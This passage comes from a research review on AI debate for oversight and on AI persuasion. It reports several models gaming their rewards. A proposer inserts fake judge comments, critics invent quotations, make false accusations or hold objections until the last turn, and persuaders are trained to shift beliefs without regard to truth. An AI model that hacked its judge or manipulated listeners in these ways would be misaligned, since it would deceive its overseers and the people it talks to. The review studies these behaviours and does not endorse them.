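| A debate | 77% |

The consultants in the third row never see each other's speeches, so they cannot reply. Hearing a case for both answers therefore accounts for seven points of the nine-point accuracy gap between one consultant and debate. Judges were also as accurate after one-turn debates, which allow no reply, as after two-turn debates. This fits poorly with the theory behind debate, which relies on one debater refuting the other's lies.

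### When the judge's verdict is the reward

Stronger training gives models more opportunity to find a judge's weaknesses. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, researchers at Google DeepMind tested whether an opponent can prevent this. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which another model's verdicts determine a model's reward. Reward hacking means earning a high reward by exploiting errors in those verdicts instead of doing the task well.

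The researchers trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition mathematics, with the smaller Flash Lite as judge. In the comparison case, Alice solves a problem and the judge decides whether her answer is correct. In the debate version, Bob criticises her solution first. The judge votes eight times, and each debater's reward is their share of the votes, so if six votes go to Alice, she receives 0.75 and Bob receives 0.25. Alice and Bob are the same model in two roles, and the researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results.

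Without Bob, Alice soon learned to hack the judge by inserting comments that posed as the judge's own. These appeared in about 90% of her answers by the time training was 30% complete, and in nearly all of them by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500. Alice's rewards went up while her accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell. With Bob, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed there. Training directly on the right answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between that and training without Bob. The gain of two percentage points is modest. It matters more that accuracy didn't fall afterward, because in fields without an answer key, a developer couldn't tell when a decline had started.

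Bob's behaviour was less reassuring. In early runs he won almost every debate by writing at length, because the judge favoured longer text, so the researchers had to limit his critiques to 150 words. He pointed out real gaps in Alice's solutions but also quibbled over the wording of problems. By late in training he rarely conceded that a solution was right, even when instructed to confirm correct solutions.

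When the judge was deliberately weakened, Alice's opponent made up quotations and falsely accused her of misreading the question. The judge stayed more accurate when Alice could reply, although she too began using capital letters and making accusations.

In their summary of *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the researchers defend some of this. They reason that a developer would deploy only Alice's first answer, so Bob can argue like a defence attorney, and even lie, as long as he makes her answers better. They still list his judge hacking as one of the main drawbacks. Discarding Bob's speeches also doesn't undo the effect of his training on Alice, since they share weights.

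They also tried rewarding Bob for convincing the judge of the truth, this time using the answer key, but he made slow progress. He learned to classify solutions accurately as right or wrong when that was his only task, so convincing the judge of the truth was evidently harder than recognising it.

Another team ran a similar experiment in 2026 with the open model Qwen3-30B and a weaker judge, Llama 3.1 8B. Their critic, which spoke twice, learned to say in its first turn that the solution looked correct, then denounce it in the last turn, when the proposer could no longer answer. The judge increasingly rejected correct solutions, but the proposer's accuracy kept rising and ended above that of a model trained without a critic.

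A bad judge can still provide a useful reward if it favours right answers even slightly. If it accepts 30% of right solutions and 10% of wrong ones, it makes many mistakes, but a right solution still earns more reward on average. The result comes from one training run for each version. The Google DeepMind researchers note that the Qwen model could already solve most of the problems, and think this led the other team to restrict how long it could reason.

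### Does the critic need to be persuasive?

These training experiments both give the proposer an opponent and make that opponent more persuasive. *Debate with self-play Best-of-N optimization*, from the research group Arcadia Alignment, separates these two changes. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 solutions to each problem and 50 critiques of each solution, and had a weaker model score every pairing. They could then calculate what would happen if either side submitted only its most persuasive attempts.

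On programming problems, selecting the solutions the judge liked best raised the win rate but lowered accuracy when there was no critic. Adding an ordinary critique removed this effect. Replacing it with the most persuasive of ten critiques made no measurable difference. On abstract visual puzzles, selecting solutions this way improved accuracy by about 20 points even without a critic.

These results come from only 28 questions, and the estimates become noisier as selection gets stronger, so a small benefit could have gone unnoticed. The researchers also think a stronger critic might matter once the proposer has learned to get past an ordinary one. For now, their experiment gives more support for having a critic than for making the critic more persuasive.

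### A protocol that failed to train

When Guan and Hou tried to train models on prover-estimator debate, neither the prover nor the estimator learned its role. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%. In a sample transcript from a trained model, the estimator kept giving estimates near 50% even though it could read the story, and the prover produced subclaims that had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support.

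Guan and Hou attribute this to a structural mismatch between the protocol's incentives and what training can teach, but their evidence for this explanation is weak. The models had between one and eight billion parameters, far fewer than leading models, and measurements from the main experiment show that the prover barely changed from its starting point. The abstract describes agents exploiting the estimator's weaknesses, but a prover that hardly learned anything is poor evidence of what the incentives would teach a capable one. Guan and Hou list model size, shallow debates and the lack of any direct test of obfuscated arguments among the study's limitations.

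### Tasks with nothing hidden

In the QuALITY experiments, the judge cannot answer properly without help because only the debaters can see the story. Future supervisors will more often see the same material as the model but understand it less well. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested both situations on nine tasks, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the debater and judges of various strengths.

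Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy across the tasks. Compared with the judges' unaided answers, debate had mixed results. When the debaters had an article that the judge could not see, debate improved the accuracy of every judge except the weakest, Gemma 7B. Giving the judge the article improved accuracy more than any debate did.

On text questions where the judge had the same information as the debaters, such as mathematics and logic questions, debate made GPT-3.5 a slightly more accurate judge and did not significantly change Gemini 1.0 Pro's accuracy. Gemma 7B was less accurate with debate than when it answered alone, and so was Gemini 1.5 Pro when it judged debates between copies of itself.

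The link between persuasiveness and accuracy was also weaker. Debaters with higher Elo ratings led to somewhat more accurate verdicts when there was a hidden article, but this trend was much weaker without one. Picking the most persuasive of four arguments seemed to raise a debater's rating without significantly improving judges' accuracy. Another group repeated the tournament with seven models and also found that the link held when information was hidden but not when the gap was in reasoning ability.

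Kenton and colleagues also tested models defending the answer they would have chosen themselves, which is closer to the original rules of debate. Judges found a lone consultant equally convincing whether it had chosen correctly or not. In debate, they caught many more of the wrong choices but also rejected more of the right ones. Overall, judges were about as accurate in debate as with a consultant when nothing was hidden from them, and less accurate in debate when the task relied on an article they couldn't see. Debate could still be better for training because it would reward fewer wrong answers, and rewarding a wrong answer teaches the model to repeat it.

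### Checking a critique or taking its word

Some judges benefit from debate even when they can see all the information. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested debate on programming problems and visual logic puzzles. A stronger model proposed a solution, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker judge decided whether it was correct.

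Judges were scored with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to performance on right and wrong solutions. This matters because a judge can look accurate by approving everything. Claude Opus 4.5 always agreed with the consultant, which made it 60.8% accurate, but its macro-F1 was only 0.378 out of 1.

Debate improved macro-F1 by 7 to 16 points over consultancy in three of five pairings of models and made no difference in the other two. In the successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge usually worked through the problem itself. In the other two, the critic had no such advantage, and the judge summarised the critique instead of checking it. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B did its own checking in 82% of the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed from consultancy, but only 31% of those from debate, so having a critic seems to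 have made it less careful.

In a later update, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), Elasky and colleagues added mathematics and counted improvements in five of eight pairings. In one of these, gpt-oss-20B scored 0.746 on mathematics with debate and 0.682 with consultancy, but 0.750 when it saw only the proposed solution. Here, debate avoided the harm of a one-sided defence but did not make the judge more accurate than it was with the solution alone.

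The update also casts doubt on how much the successful judges check the work. On programming problems, the larger Qwen judge had a recall of 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. The researchers suspect that judges mostly accept the critic's opinion without checking it. This seems to conflict with their earlier finding that the same judge checked the work at least 94% of the time, but that figure covered only correct verdicts. A judge that follows a good critic will get good results until the critic makes a mistake or has a reason to lie.

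Julian Michael, one of Arnesen's co-authors, objected that Elasky and colleagues' version isn't really adversarial debate because the critic is free to agree, and called it a "scaffolded grader". Elasky and colleagues accept that it is collaborative and plan to train models under both collaborative and adversarial rules. Their results therefore support getting a second opinion, but are weaker evidence of what happens when both sides are determined to win.

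### Judges who already have an opinion

The QuALITY judges had no reason to care what happened in a science-fiction story, but people often come to real disputes with beliefs of their own. Rahman and colleagues (2025) studied judges with such beliefs, both human and model, and divided them into mainstream and sceptical groups by their prior views. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used a similar division in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They recruited 507 people in total and chose ten unfamiliar scientific and technological topics, such as mirror life and supersonic aircraft, so that about half the judges would start with a false belief.

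Each person chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single consultant, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which was not a significant change. Debate helped people correct their beliefs even without a hidden text or a tool for verifying quotations, but their final answers were only a little more accurate than a coin toss. On related questions that the debate had not covered, accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%. Carro and colleagues say this shows that the benefit carried over, but the increase was not statistically significant.

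Model judges improved less consistently than human judges. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though the drop could have been chance. Both models already answered most questions correctly, so they had less room to improve.

Combining human judges' votes, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%, but no way of combining model judges produced a significant improvement. When panels of similar models discussed the question, outnumbered judges gave in more often if they were right than if they were wrong, even when the judges who were right had been more confident. The pattern reversed in panels of different models. The advantage of truth that Khan and colleagues measured therefore doesn't appear in every setting where models argue.

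### What the successful experiments have in common

Debate works best when the debaters have useful knowledge that the judge lacks, such as what a story contains, how a technical subject works or which solutions are wrong. A judge that is already as good as the debaters has little to gain from them, and several such judges did worse.

The judge also needs evidence it can check. Khan and colleagues tested this by letting debaters use only quotations, only arguments, or both. Model judges were most accurate with quotations alone and least accurate with arguments alone. Adding arguments to the quotations made judges less accurate because it helped the debater defending the wrong answer. In this setting, persuasive debaters helped the judge largely by finding better evidence. Khan and colleagues warn that without verified quotations, a dishonest debater could invent a different story that supports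 its answer.

Successful experiments often limit how debaters can persuade. Khan and colleagues imposed strict word limits after finding that longer arguments won more debates before model judges, even when the arguments were worse. Google DeepMind's debate training depended on similar limits. The limits remove an easy way to exploit the judge but may stop an honest critic from explaining a subtle error.

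Rebuttals have improved judges' accuracy less than the theory would suggest. Experiments by Khan, Kenton, Arnesen, Elasky and their respective colleagues all found that further rounds added little or nothing to accuracy, and Khan's weaker judges became less accurate after two rounds. The exceptions come from experiments where the proposer was under pressure to please the judge. In the Arcadia Alignment experiment, a reply from the proposer improved accuracy on programming problems and visual puzzles but reduced it on formal mathematical proofs. A reply also helped Google DeepMind's weakened judge, which suggests that replies are useful mainly when a judge is too weak to recognize a critic's misleading arguments without help.

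## What does a model gain by predicting what its listener believes?

A debater can try to predict its opponent's next objection, or what the judge will find convincing. *Strategic Planning and Rationalizing on Trees Make LLMs Better Debaters* (2025) describes TreeDebater, a system that does both. It prepares for a debate by mapping out likely attacks and replies, and revises its speeches using feedback from a simulated audience. The feedback gave the speeches a more human tone, which may have put off listeners who wanted an objective statement.

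Predicting objections mostly helps oversight. A debater that predicts its opponent will catch a false claim has a reason not to make it, and its prepared answers to objections give the judge more information. Predicting the judge is riskier, because a mistake, a fear or a liking for long answers may be what sways the judge. In the earlier drug example, a model that predicts the patient's fear of surgery can use it to choose which true statement to make, and in a private chat no opponent will supply the facts it leaves out.

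Honest debaters also need to understand the judge, because to correct a false belief they have to find a premise the judge already accepts. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) makes the related point that a biased judge will change their mind only if the debaters are persuasive.

Researchers often call all of this opponent modelling. The term is confusing when a model talks to one person, since the "opponent" who raises objections is also the person the model is trying to convince.

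### How ToMAP works

In *ToMAP* (short for Theory of Mind Augmented Persuader), Han, Liu and You (2026) trained small models to persuade a listener of this kind. Theory of mind is the ability to work out what others believe or want. One model argues for a claim, and another, which starts out disagreeing, replies. Each speaks three times. The training topics come from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue them out of their opinions.

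Before each turn, the persuader receives two kinds of prediction:

1. **Counterclaims.** The persuader lists reasons someone might have for rejecting the claim, and three of these go into its instructions.
2. **Attitudes.** A separate, much smaller network reads the conversation so far and estimates how strongly the listener agrees with each counterclaim.

In an example about the US vice-presidency, the attitude predictor estimates that the listener fully accepts that the vice-president helps with executive duties but is neutral on whether the casting vote in the Senate matters. The persuader can use these estimates to identify where the listener is least certain.

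After each exchange, the listener rates its agreement with the claim, Q, and with the opposite claim, not-Q, from 0 to 4. Han and colleagues use both ratings because language models sometimes agree with a claim and also with its opposite. They combine them into one score between 0 and 1:

S = 0.5 + (agreement with Q − agreement with not-Q) / 8.

When the score rises, the persuader's reward is the rise divided by the room that was left:

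reward = (S after − S before) / (1 − S before).

Suppose the listener first rates Q at 1 and not-Q at 3, so S is 0.25. After the persuader's next argument, the listener rates both at 2, so S is 0.5. S has risen by 0.25 out of a possible 0.75, which gives a reward of 0.33. The same rise from 0.75 to 1 would give a reward of 1, because the last step towards complete agreement is assumed to be the hardest. If S falls, the formula divides the loss by the previous S, so a drop from 0.25 to 0 gives a reward of -1.

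ToMAP's reward does not depend on whether the persuader's statements are true. Its smaller terms cover formatting, length and repetition. The persuader's instructions forbid unverified information, but the reward does not enforce this, so a false statement receives the same reward as an equally persuasive true one. Debate also rewards a model only for the judge's verdict, but it trains an opponent that benefits from exposing errors. ToMAP's listener can point out a fallacy, but it gets no reward for doing so.

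### What the predictions added

Han and colleagues tested the trained persuaders on three sets of topics and three listeners, only one of which they had used in training. The table shows how far S moved over a conversation, in percentage points, for a three-billion-parameter version built on the open model Qwen2.5.

| Listener | Before training | Reinforcement learning only | ToMAP | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
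| Qwen2.5 7B (used in training) | 8.4 | 14.7 | 19.2 | 10.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.4 | 12.9 | 11.3 | 3.3 |
| Phi-4 | 21.5 | 16.2 | 22.0 | 24.2 |
| Average | 11.8 | 14.6 | 17.5 | 12.5 |

The small ToMAP model beat the far larger GPT-4o by an average of five points. Its clearest advantage was with the listener it had trained on. With Llama 3.1 it did worse than the version trained without predictions, and with Phi-4 it barely improved on the untrained model and fell behind GPT-4o. A second ToMAP persuader, built on Llama 3.2, averaged 24.4 points, compared with 21.8 for reinforcement learning alone.

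Han and colleagues also separated the effects of the two kinds of prediction. With the listener used in training, a persuader that received only the counterclaims moved S by about 12 points, less than reinforcement learning achieved without predictions. Adding the estimated attitudes raised this to 19. So the gain came from knowing which objections this listener held, which is also the riskier thing for a persuader to know.

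The predictions did not have to be very accurate. The attitude predictor chose the right one of five ratings about 60% of the time, compared with 40% for GPT-4o, yet persuaders that received the listener's true ratings did hardly any better than those that received its predictions. Training mattered more, since giving the same predictions to untrained models helped them little or not at all.

The persuader did not obviously learn to manipulate. When GPT-4o labelled its arguments, it found more appeals to common ground than in the untrained model's and more answers to objections the listener had not yet raised, but fewer rhetorical devices and fewer appeals to what others think. It also found more gradual concession, Han and colleagues' term for getting the listener to accept a mild point and then leading them towards a more controversial one. This can be good teaching or a sales trick, depending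 on whether the later steps follow from the earlier ones.

All these listeners were models. To check their ratings, human experts read 100 of the conversations and judged the listener's final position. They agreed with the listener's own rating 78% of the time (a kappa of 0.725, which corrects for chance agreement), so the ratings usually matched the conversations. This check doesn't show whether the same arguments would have persuaded a person, because nobody tried to persuade the experts.

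### Choosing what to disclose

ToMAP's persuader can use any argument. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You) starts from the narrower case of Bayesian persuasion, in which the sender can influence a rational listener only by choosing what to disclose.

A hypothetical drug test shows how much a sender can gain without lying. Suppose a drug would help three in ten patients, and a patient will take it only if it has at least a 50% chance of helping her. With no further information, nobody takes it. A perfect test would lead three in ten to take it. The manufacturer instead designs a test that comes out positive for everyone the drug would help and for three in seven of the others. Six in ten patients now test positive. Half of those patients would benefit, which meets the 50% threshold, so all of them take the drug, even though they know exactly how the test works.

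The manufacturer sells twice as much as it would under full disclosure. Patients are on average no better off than with no test, because a positive result gives them only even odds.

The sender's success depends on knowing the listener. If patients wanted at least a 60% chance of benefit before taking the drug, the original test would persuade nobody. The manufacturer would have to limit false positives to two in seven of the patients the drug wouldn't help, and only half of all patients would take it. In this theory, a sender that can predict what the listener believes and what would change her decision can work out how much of the truth it can leave out and still persuade her.

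Cheng and You built simulations in which one model, the sender, tries to move another along a seven-step scale from strong opposition to strong support. The sender's reward depends on the listener's final position, regardless of the facts. Training a three-billion-parameter Llama model this way raised its average gain over three rounds from 0.21 to 0.38 of a step. DeepSeek-R1 gained 1.27 steps without this training. As the theory predicts, listeners who were already strongly opposed moved less than those with medium or high confidence in the claim.

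The improvement carried over to two listeners that were not part of the sender's training, though it was small for one. Cheng and You take this as evidence that the sender did not merely learn to exploit one model.

In these simulations, unlike in the theory, the sender does not commit to a disclosure rule before it sees the facts, so the listener has no rule to take into account. Cheng and You acknowledge that models are not the fully rational listeners the theory assumes. They describe their framework as focused on truthful persuasion that improves people's welfare, but the reward measures neither truthfulness nor welfare.

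### Do simulated listeners change their minds as people do?

In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) found that ordinary language models are poor substitutes for human listeners. They tested a "naive" persuader that just repeats every turn that the proposition is true or that it is false. With an ordinary model as the listener, this persuader ranked second out of six, ahead of most of the leading models it competed with. In one conversation about government censorship of the internet, repetition moved the listener's belief from 0.03 to 0.92 on a scale of 0 to 1, while GPT-5's arguments hardly moved it.

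Any persuader that learns from such listeners has this problem. ToMAP penalizes repeated wording, which blocks the crudest version of the trick, but other empty arguments may persuade a model just as well and still fail with a person.

Moore and colleagues had GPT-5 argue with volunteers, who rated their belief after every message. Most earlier studies asked for ratings only before and after the conversation. Roughly half the volunteers barely changed their ratings. The others shifted by an average of about 44 points out of 100, mostly early on, and then moved partway back. Messages that relied on authority were associated with smaller shifts, both in this small sample and in the debates Salvi and colleagues had collected earlier. This is only a correlation, but ToMAP's persuader also learned to rely less on authority.

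Moore and colleagues then built a simulated listener with an explicit set of beliefs. It uses a Bayesian network, a map of how belief in one statement affects belief in others. Someone who thinks short videos reduce attention spans, for example, is more likely to agree that social media makes people stupid. Each persuasive message goes through three stages:

1. A language model splits the message into separate claims and marks which beliefs each one bears on.
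2. The network raises or lowers those beliefs. The size of the change depends on how relevant the claim is and whether this listener responds more to logic, emotion or authority.
3. A language model writes a reply that fits the new beliefs.

Bare repetition came last among the six persuaders with the simulated listener. GPT-5.4 rated how human the conversations seemed, giving the simulated listener 81 out of 100, real people 80 and ordinary model listeners about 64.

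That test relies on a language model to judge what seems human. A stricter test compared the simulated listeners' final beliefs with those of real people who started from similar positions. The new simulator had an average error of 0.143, against 0.145 for both ordinary model listeners. The difference is tiny, and the test covered only one proposition, so Moore and colleagues treat it as a pilot result.

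A faithful simulator would help people spot manipulation before a model is released, but it would also help them train a manipulative model. Barnes estimated the cost of training on human feedback by assuming that people would be paid for millions of conversations, whereas a simulator could supply those conversations for the price of running the models. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that people could use this work to optimise manipulation. They have not yet tested whether a persuader that does well against their simulator also does well with people.

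### Does personal information help a model persuade people?

The most direct evidence on people comes from studies of personalisation, in which a model uses facts about someone to tailor its message to them. The best-known positive result is from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025). In that study, 900 people took part in ten-minute online debates on topics such as school uniforms, against either another person or GPT-4. Some opponents also received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation.

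When GPT-4 had those facts, the odds of a participant agreeing more with their opponent were 81% higher than when the opponent was a human who lacked them. Without the facts, GPT-4 did not significantly outperform people. Human opponents did not detectably benefit from the facts, although they had only a few minutes to use them.

Those results compare GPT-4 with people, so they don't show what the personal facts added. That requires comparing GPT-4 with the facts to GPT-4 without them. Salvi and colleagues first reported that difference as significant, but they had made a calculation error. *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, September 2026) put the gain at 49%, with a 95% confidence interval from a 3% loss to a 128% gain. That range includes both no effect and a large one, so the study alone can't establish that personalisation helped.

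Larger studies of political opinion have found little or no benefit. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024), GPT-4 wrote 200-word messages using one to nine facts about each reader. These moved opinions by 4.8 percentage points on average, while a generic message moved them by 6.2, a difference that could be due to chance. Using more facts made no clear difference.

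*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found no clear advantage for tailored messages in two experiments, each with more than 1,800 people. The experiments had enough participants to detect a difference of two points.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran by far the largest test, with almost 77,000 people in Britain. They tried three methods:

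- adding the person's initial opinion, and their reasons for it, to the model's instructions
- training the model on conversations that included this information along with facts such as age, ideology and party
- using all of this information to choose the most persuasive of several possible replies.

Personalisation increased opinion change by 0.43 percentage points on average, and no method of personalising increased it by more than one point. The average conversation moved opinions by about nine points, so the model could achieve nearly all of the effect without a profile of the user.

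Differences in design may explain some of the disagreement:

In Hackenburg's conversations, people discussed their own opinions, and a model without a personal profile could still respond to their objections. The experiment therefore measured only what the facts in the profile added. In Salvi's debates, people defended an assigned side, so their arguments were a poorer guide to what they believed, and the personal facts may have been more useful. ToMAP bases its predictions on the conversation itself rather than on a profile.

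Salvi and colleagues limited GPT-4 to one or two sentences at each stage of the debate. Choosing the right point may matter more under that limit than in a long conversation, where a model can try many arguments. Salvi and colleagues found no difference in writing style between the personalised and unpersonalised versions, and suspect that the facts GPT-4 had about its listener changed which issues it raised.

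In Salvi's debates, arguing for an assigned side tended to push participants towards it, except when their opponent was GPT-4 with personal facts about them. Personalisation may have partly offset that push, which would not arise when people discuss their own opinions.

The benefit of tailoring may depend on which facts the model has about the listener. It is hard to tell from someone's age and party why they hold a view. Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that GPT-4 may misjudge what particular groups believe, or reduce them to stereotypes. They also suggest that the strongest arguments on the issues they studied may work on nearly everyone. Tailoring to personality may do better. Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025) found in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* that political ads matched to personality kept a persuasive advantage even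 when a pop-up warned people about the targeting.

In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, people rated messages that matched their politics as more persuasive and were willing to donate slightly more to politicians who used them. But a message that people rate highly may not change their opinion. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) cites experiments in which changing a chatbot's emotional language and personality affected trust and empathy without consistently changing donations.

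Poor tailoring can also backfire. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) reports two experiments on charity appeals in which messages tailored to the wrong kind of person raised less than generic ones. Correctly tailored messages raised more than generic ones in only one experiment. A persuader with a poor model of its listener might therefore do better with a generic message.

In *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts agreed with other researchers who warned against reading too much into their result, noting that they had tested one model and one way of instructing it. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found that most studies of AI persuasion use generic messages, so there is less evidence on personalisation than the number of studies suggests.

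Finding the right argument may also require asking questions. In *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (2025), people and OpenAI's o1-preview had to persuade someone by choosing which information to reveal. The model did far better than people when told what the listener knew and wanted, but worse than people when it had to find this out through conversation. o1-preview dates from 2024, and newer models may be better at asking questions.

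Predicting which reply will work can help a model persuade more than having personal information about the listener. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a model on tens of thousands of conversations to predict which reply would persuade a person most. In both training and use, it had personal information about the person in only about half the conversations. Choosing replies with this model made open models 2.3 points more persuasive, about five times the gain from personal information, but leading commercial models gained only 0.6 points.

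## How well can current models change people's minds, and does truth help them?

In text conversations with strangers, leading AI models now change people's opinions more than expert human persuaders do. Most models tested are also roughly as good at arguing people into false beliefs as out of them, unless their training or instructions keep them truthful.

AI's lead over experts is new. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites a pooled analysis of seven studies from 2023 to 2025, which found that AI was about as persuasive as people on average. Those studies mostly used older models, and many had them write a single message instead of holding a conversation.

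### AI against champion debaters

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 listeners and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, each listener rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with either a person or a model for a median of 14 minutes, and then rated it again. Nobody told the listeners which they were talking to. A control group chatted with ChatGPT-4o about something non-political. The table shows how much further opinions moved than in the control group.

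| Human persuaders | Effect on opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people from an online panel | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the proposals, spent an average of eight paid hours researching them, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The canvassers had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

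For the coaching, debaters spent two four-hour sessions with a tool built around the AI that had beaten them. They could practise against it, see how far each of their own conversations had moved the listener, and look up what the AI would have said at any point. Afterwards they made 54% more checkable claims per conversation, but the improvement in their persuasiveness was small enough to be due to chance. The last row of the table compares the coached debaters only with the models in the same experiment. None of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average.

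Hackenburg and colleagues limited some of the models to the elite debaters' typical message length and speed, and these models lost their lead. The debaters' messages averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half to arrive, while an unrestricted model sent 294 words in under a second. The restricted models tied with the coached debaters, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points and a 95% confidence interval from −1.7 to 1.6. The models therefore seem to have argued about as well per word as a coached champion, and to have won by saying far more.

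The restriction changed both length and speed, so the experiment can't show which mattered more. A slower partner also gives the listener time to think of objections.

### Raising money

In the fourth experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 competed with 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years. After the conversation, listeners could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a control chat, the model increased the average donation by about 21 pence and the canvassers by about 7 pence.

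Linch (2026) argues in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an essay for the research group Forethought, that the paper overstates this result, because people may give away part of a £1 bonus more readily than they would make an ordinary donation. This is a fair objection to the size of the effect, but the experiment still shows that the model could affect what people did with real money, at least within the same session.

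### What was left after ten months

Hackenburg and colleagues invited the listeners back in September 2026. Of those who had discussed policy, 2,782 replied and rated the same proposals again after a median of ten months. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, with a confidence interval from 0.4 to 3.3. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero. In the donation experiment, they gave people a new £1 bonus after about four and a half months and detected no effect from either kind of persuader.

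Hackenburg and colleagues' earlier experiments from 2025, which the previous section cited on personalisation, followed up sooner and found that about 40% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. Together, the two results suggest that more than half of the effect disappears within weeks and that a little of the rest lasts much longer. Politeness towards the researchers doesn't easily explain the part that lasts. But each participant discussed an issue only briefly, and nobody yet knows whether regular conversations with the same chatbot would sustain or increase the effect.

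### Why there is little sign of it outside experiments

Tadepalli argues that if every political campaign and intelligence agency can use superhuman persuaders, there should be signs of them, and finds none. Linch rates current AI somewhere between an average person and an average professional at persuasion, giving more weight to its apparently small effect on the world than to the experiments. Part of this disagreement is about what counts as persuasion. Linch includes mass persuasion, relationship-building and the invention of new ideologies, and a 14-minute chat about a policy tests none of these. The lack of visible signs is also weaker evidence if the persuaders are trying to stay hidden.

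The simplest explanation is that researchers paid their listeners to sit through the conversation. Simon thinks getting someone's attention is harder than persuading them once you have it. Simon cites an estimate that AI persuasion would cost a campaign $48 to $75 per voter persuaded, compared with $100 for traditional methods. AI messages cost almost nothing to produce, but the saving is modest because the estimate includes the cost of reaching people. A company whose chatbot people talk to every day already has their attention.

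### The number of claims

Hackenburg and colleagues think the models won because they put more information into each conversation. An automated system counted about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation from the unrestricted models and about 12 from the slowed ones.

Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. After controlling for the number of claims, the analysis found no detectable difference in persuasive effect between people and models. Listeners' ratings are consistent with this. When the models had to slow down, ratings for the strength of their arguments and for how much the listener had learned each fell by about 12 points out of 100, while ratings for feeling understood fell by about 7.

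The number of *accurate* claims accounted for less of the variation (75%). This is weak evidence by itself, because there were only 13 groups and a persuader that makes more claims will usually make more accurate ones too. More worryingly, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with the listener's sense that their partner had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were also linked as closely as accurate ones to the feeling of having learned a lot.

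It is less clear why more claims persuade. A listener who hears 37 claims is more likely to hear one that matters to them, which would be a good reason to change their mind. They may also take the number of claims as a sign of a strong case, a mental shortcut that a manipulator could exploit. Or each claim may add a little to the effect. The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations, so they don't show how much of the effect was rational persuasion in the sense used here.

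Claims also seem to work better on opinions than on behaviour. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that in one experiment, giving people information about the issue was among the best ways to change their attitudes but the least effective way to get them to sign a petition. In the fundraising experiment, the model was instructed to use a different kind of information, about what a donation would achieve.

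Newer models may be making more claims without any special training. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), a chatbot made 2.01 checkable claims per message, about 2.9 times the rate in the 2025 experiments, with the same persuasion instructions. The researchers think the newer model is the most likely reason, but they did not test the older and newer models side by side.

### Prompting and training for persuasion

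The idea that information drives AI persuasion came largely from those 2025 experiments, in which Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 models on 707 political issues. They report 76,977 participants across three experiments. Simon reports more than 42,000, perhaps because the larger total counts people once for each experiment they joined.

Changing a model's instructions was the simplest way to make it more persuasive. The researchers compared a basic instruction to be as persuasive as possible with instructions to use several specific strategies. Telling the model to focus on facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the basic instruction, a gain of 27%. Two strategies that persuasion researchers regard well did worse than the basic instruction: moral reframing, which presents a position in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which relies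 on listening and sharing personal experience.

They also tried post-training, the further training that a model receives after it has learned to predict text, in two forms:

1. **Imitation.** They trained open models on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment, so that the models would copy what had worked.
2. **Selection.** This is the reply-choosing method from the previous section. The predictor was a version of GPT-4o, trained on 56,283 conversations, and at every turn it chose among at least 12 possible replies.

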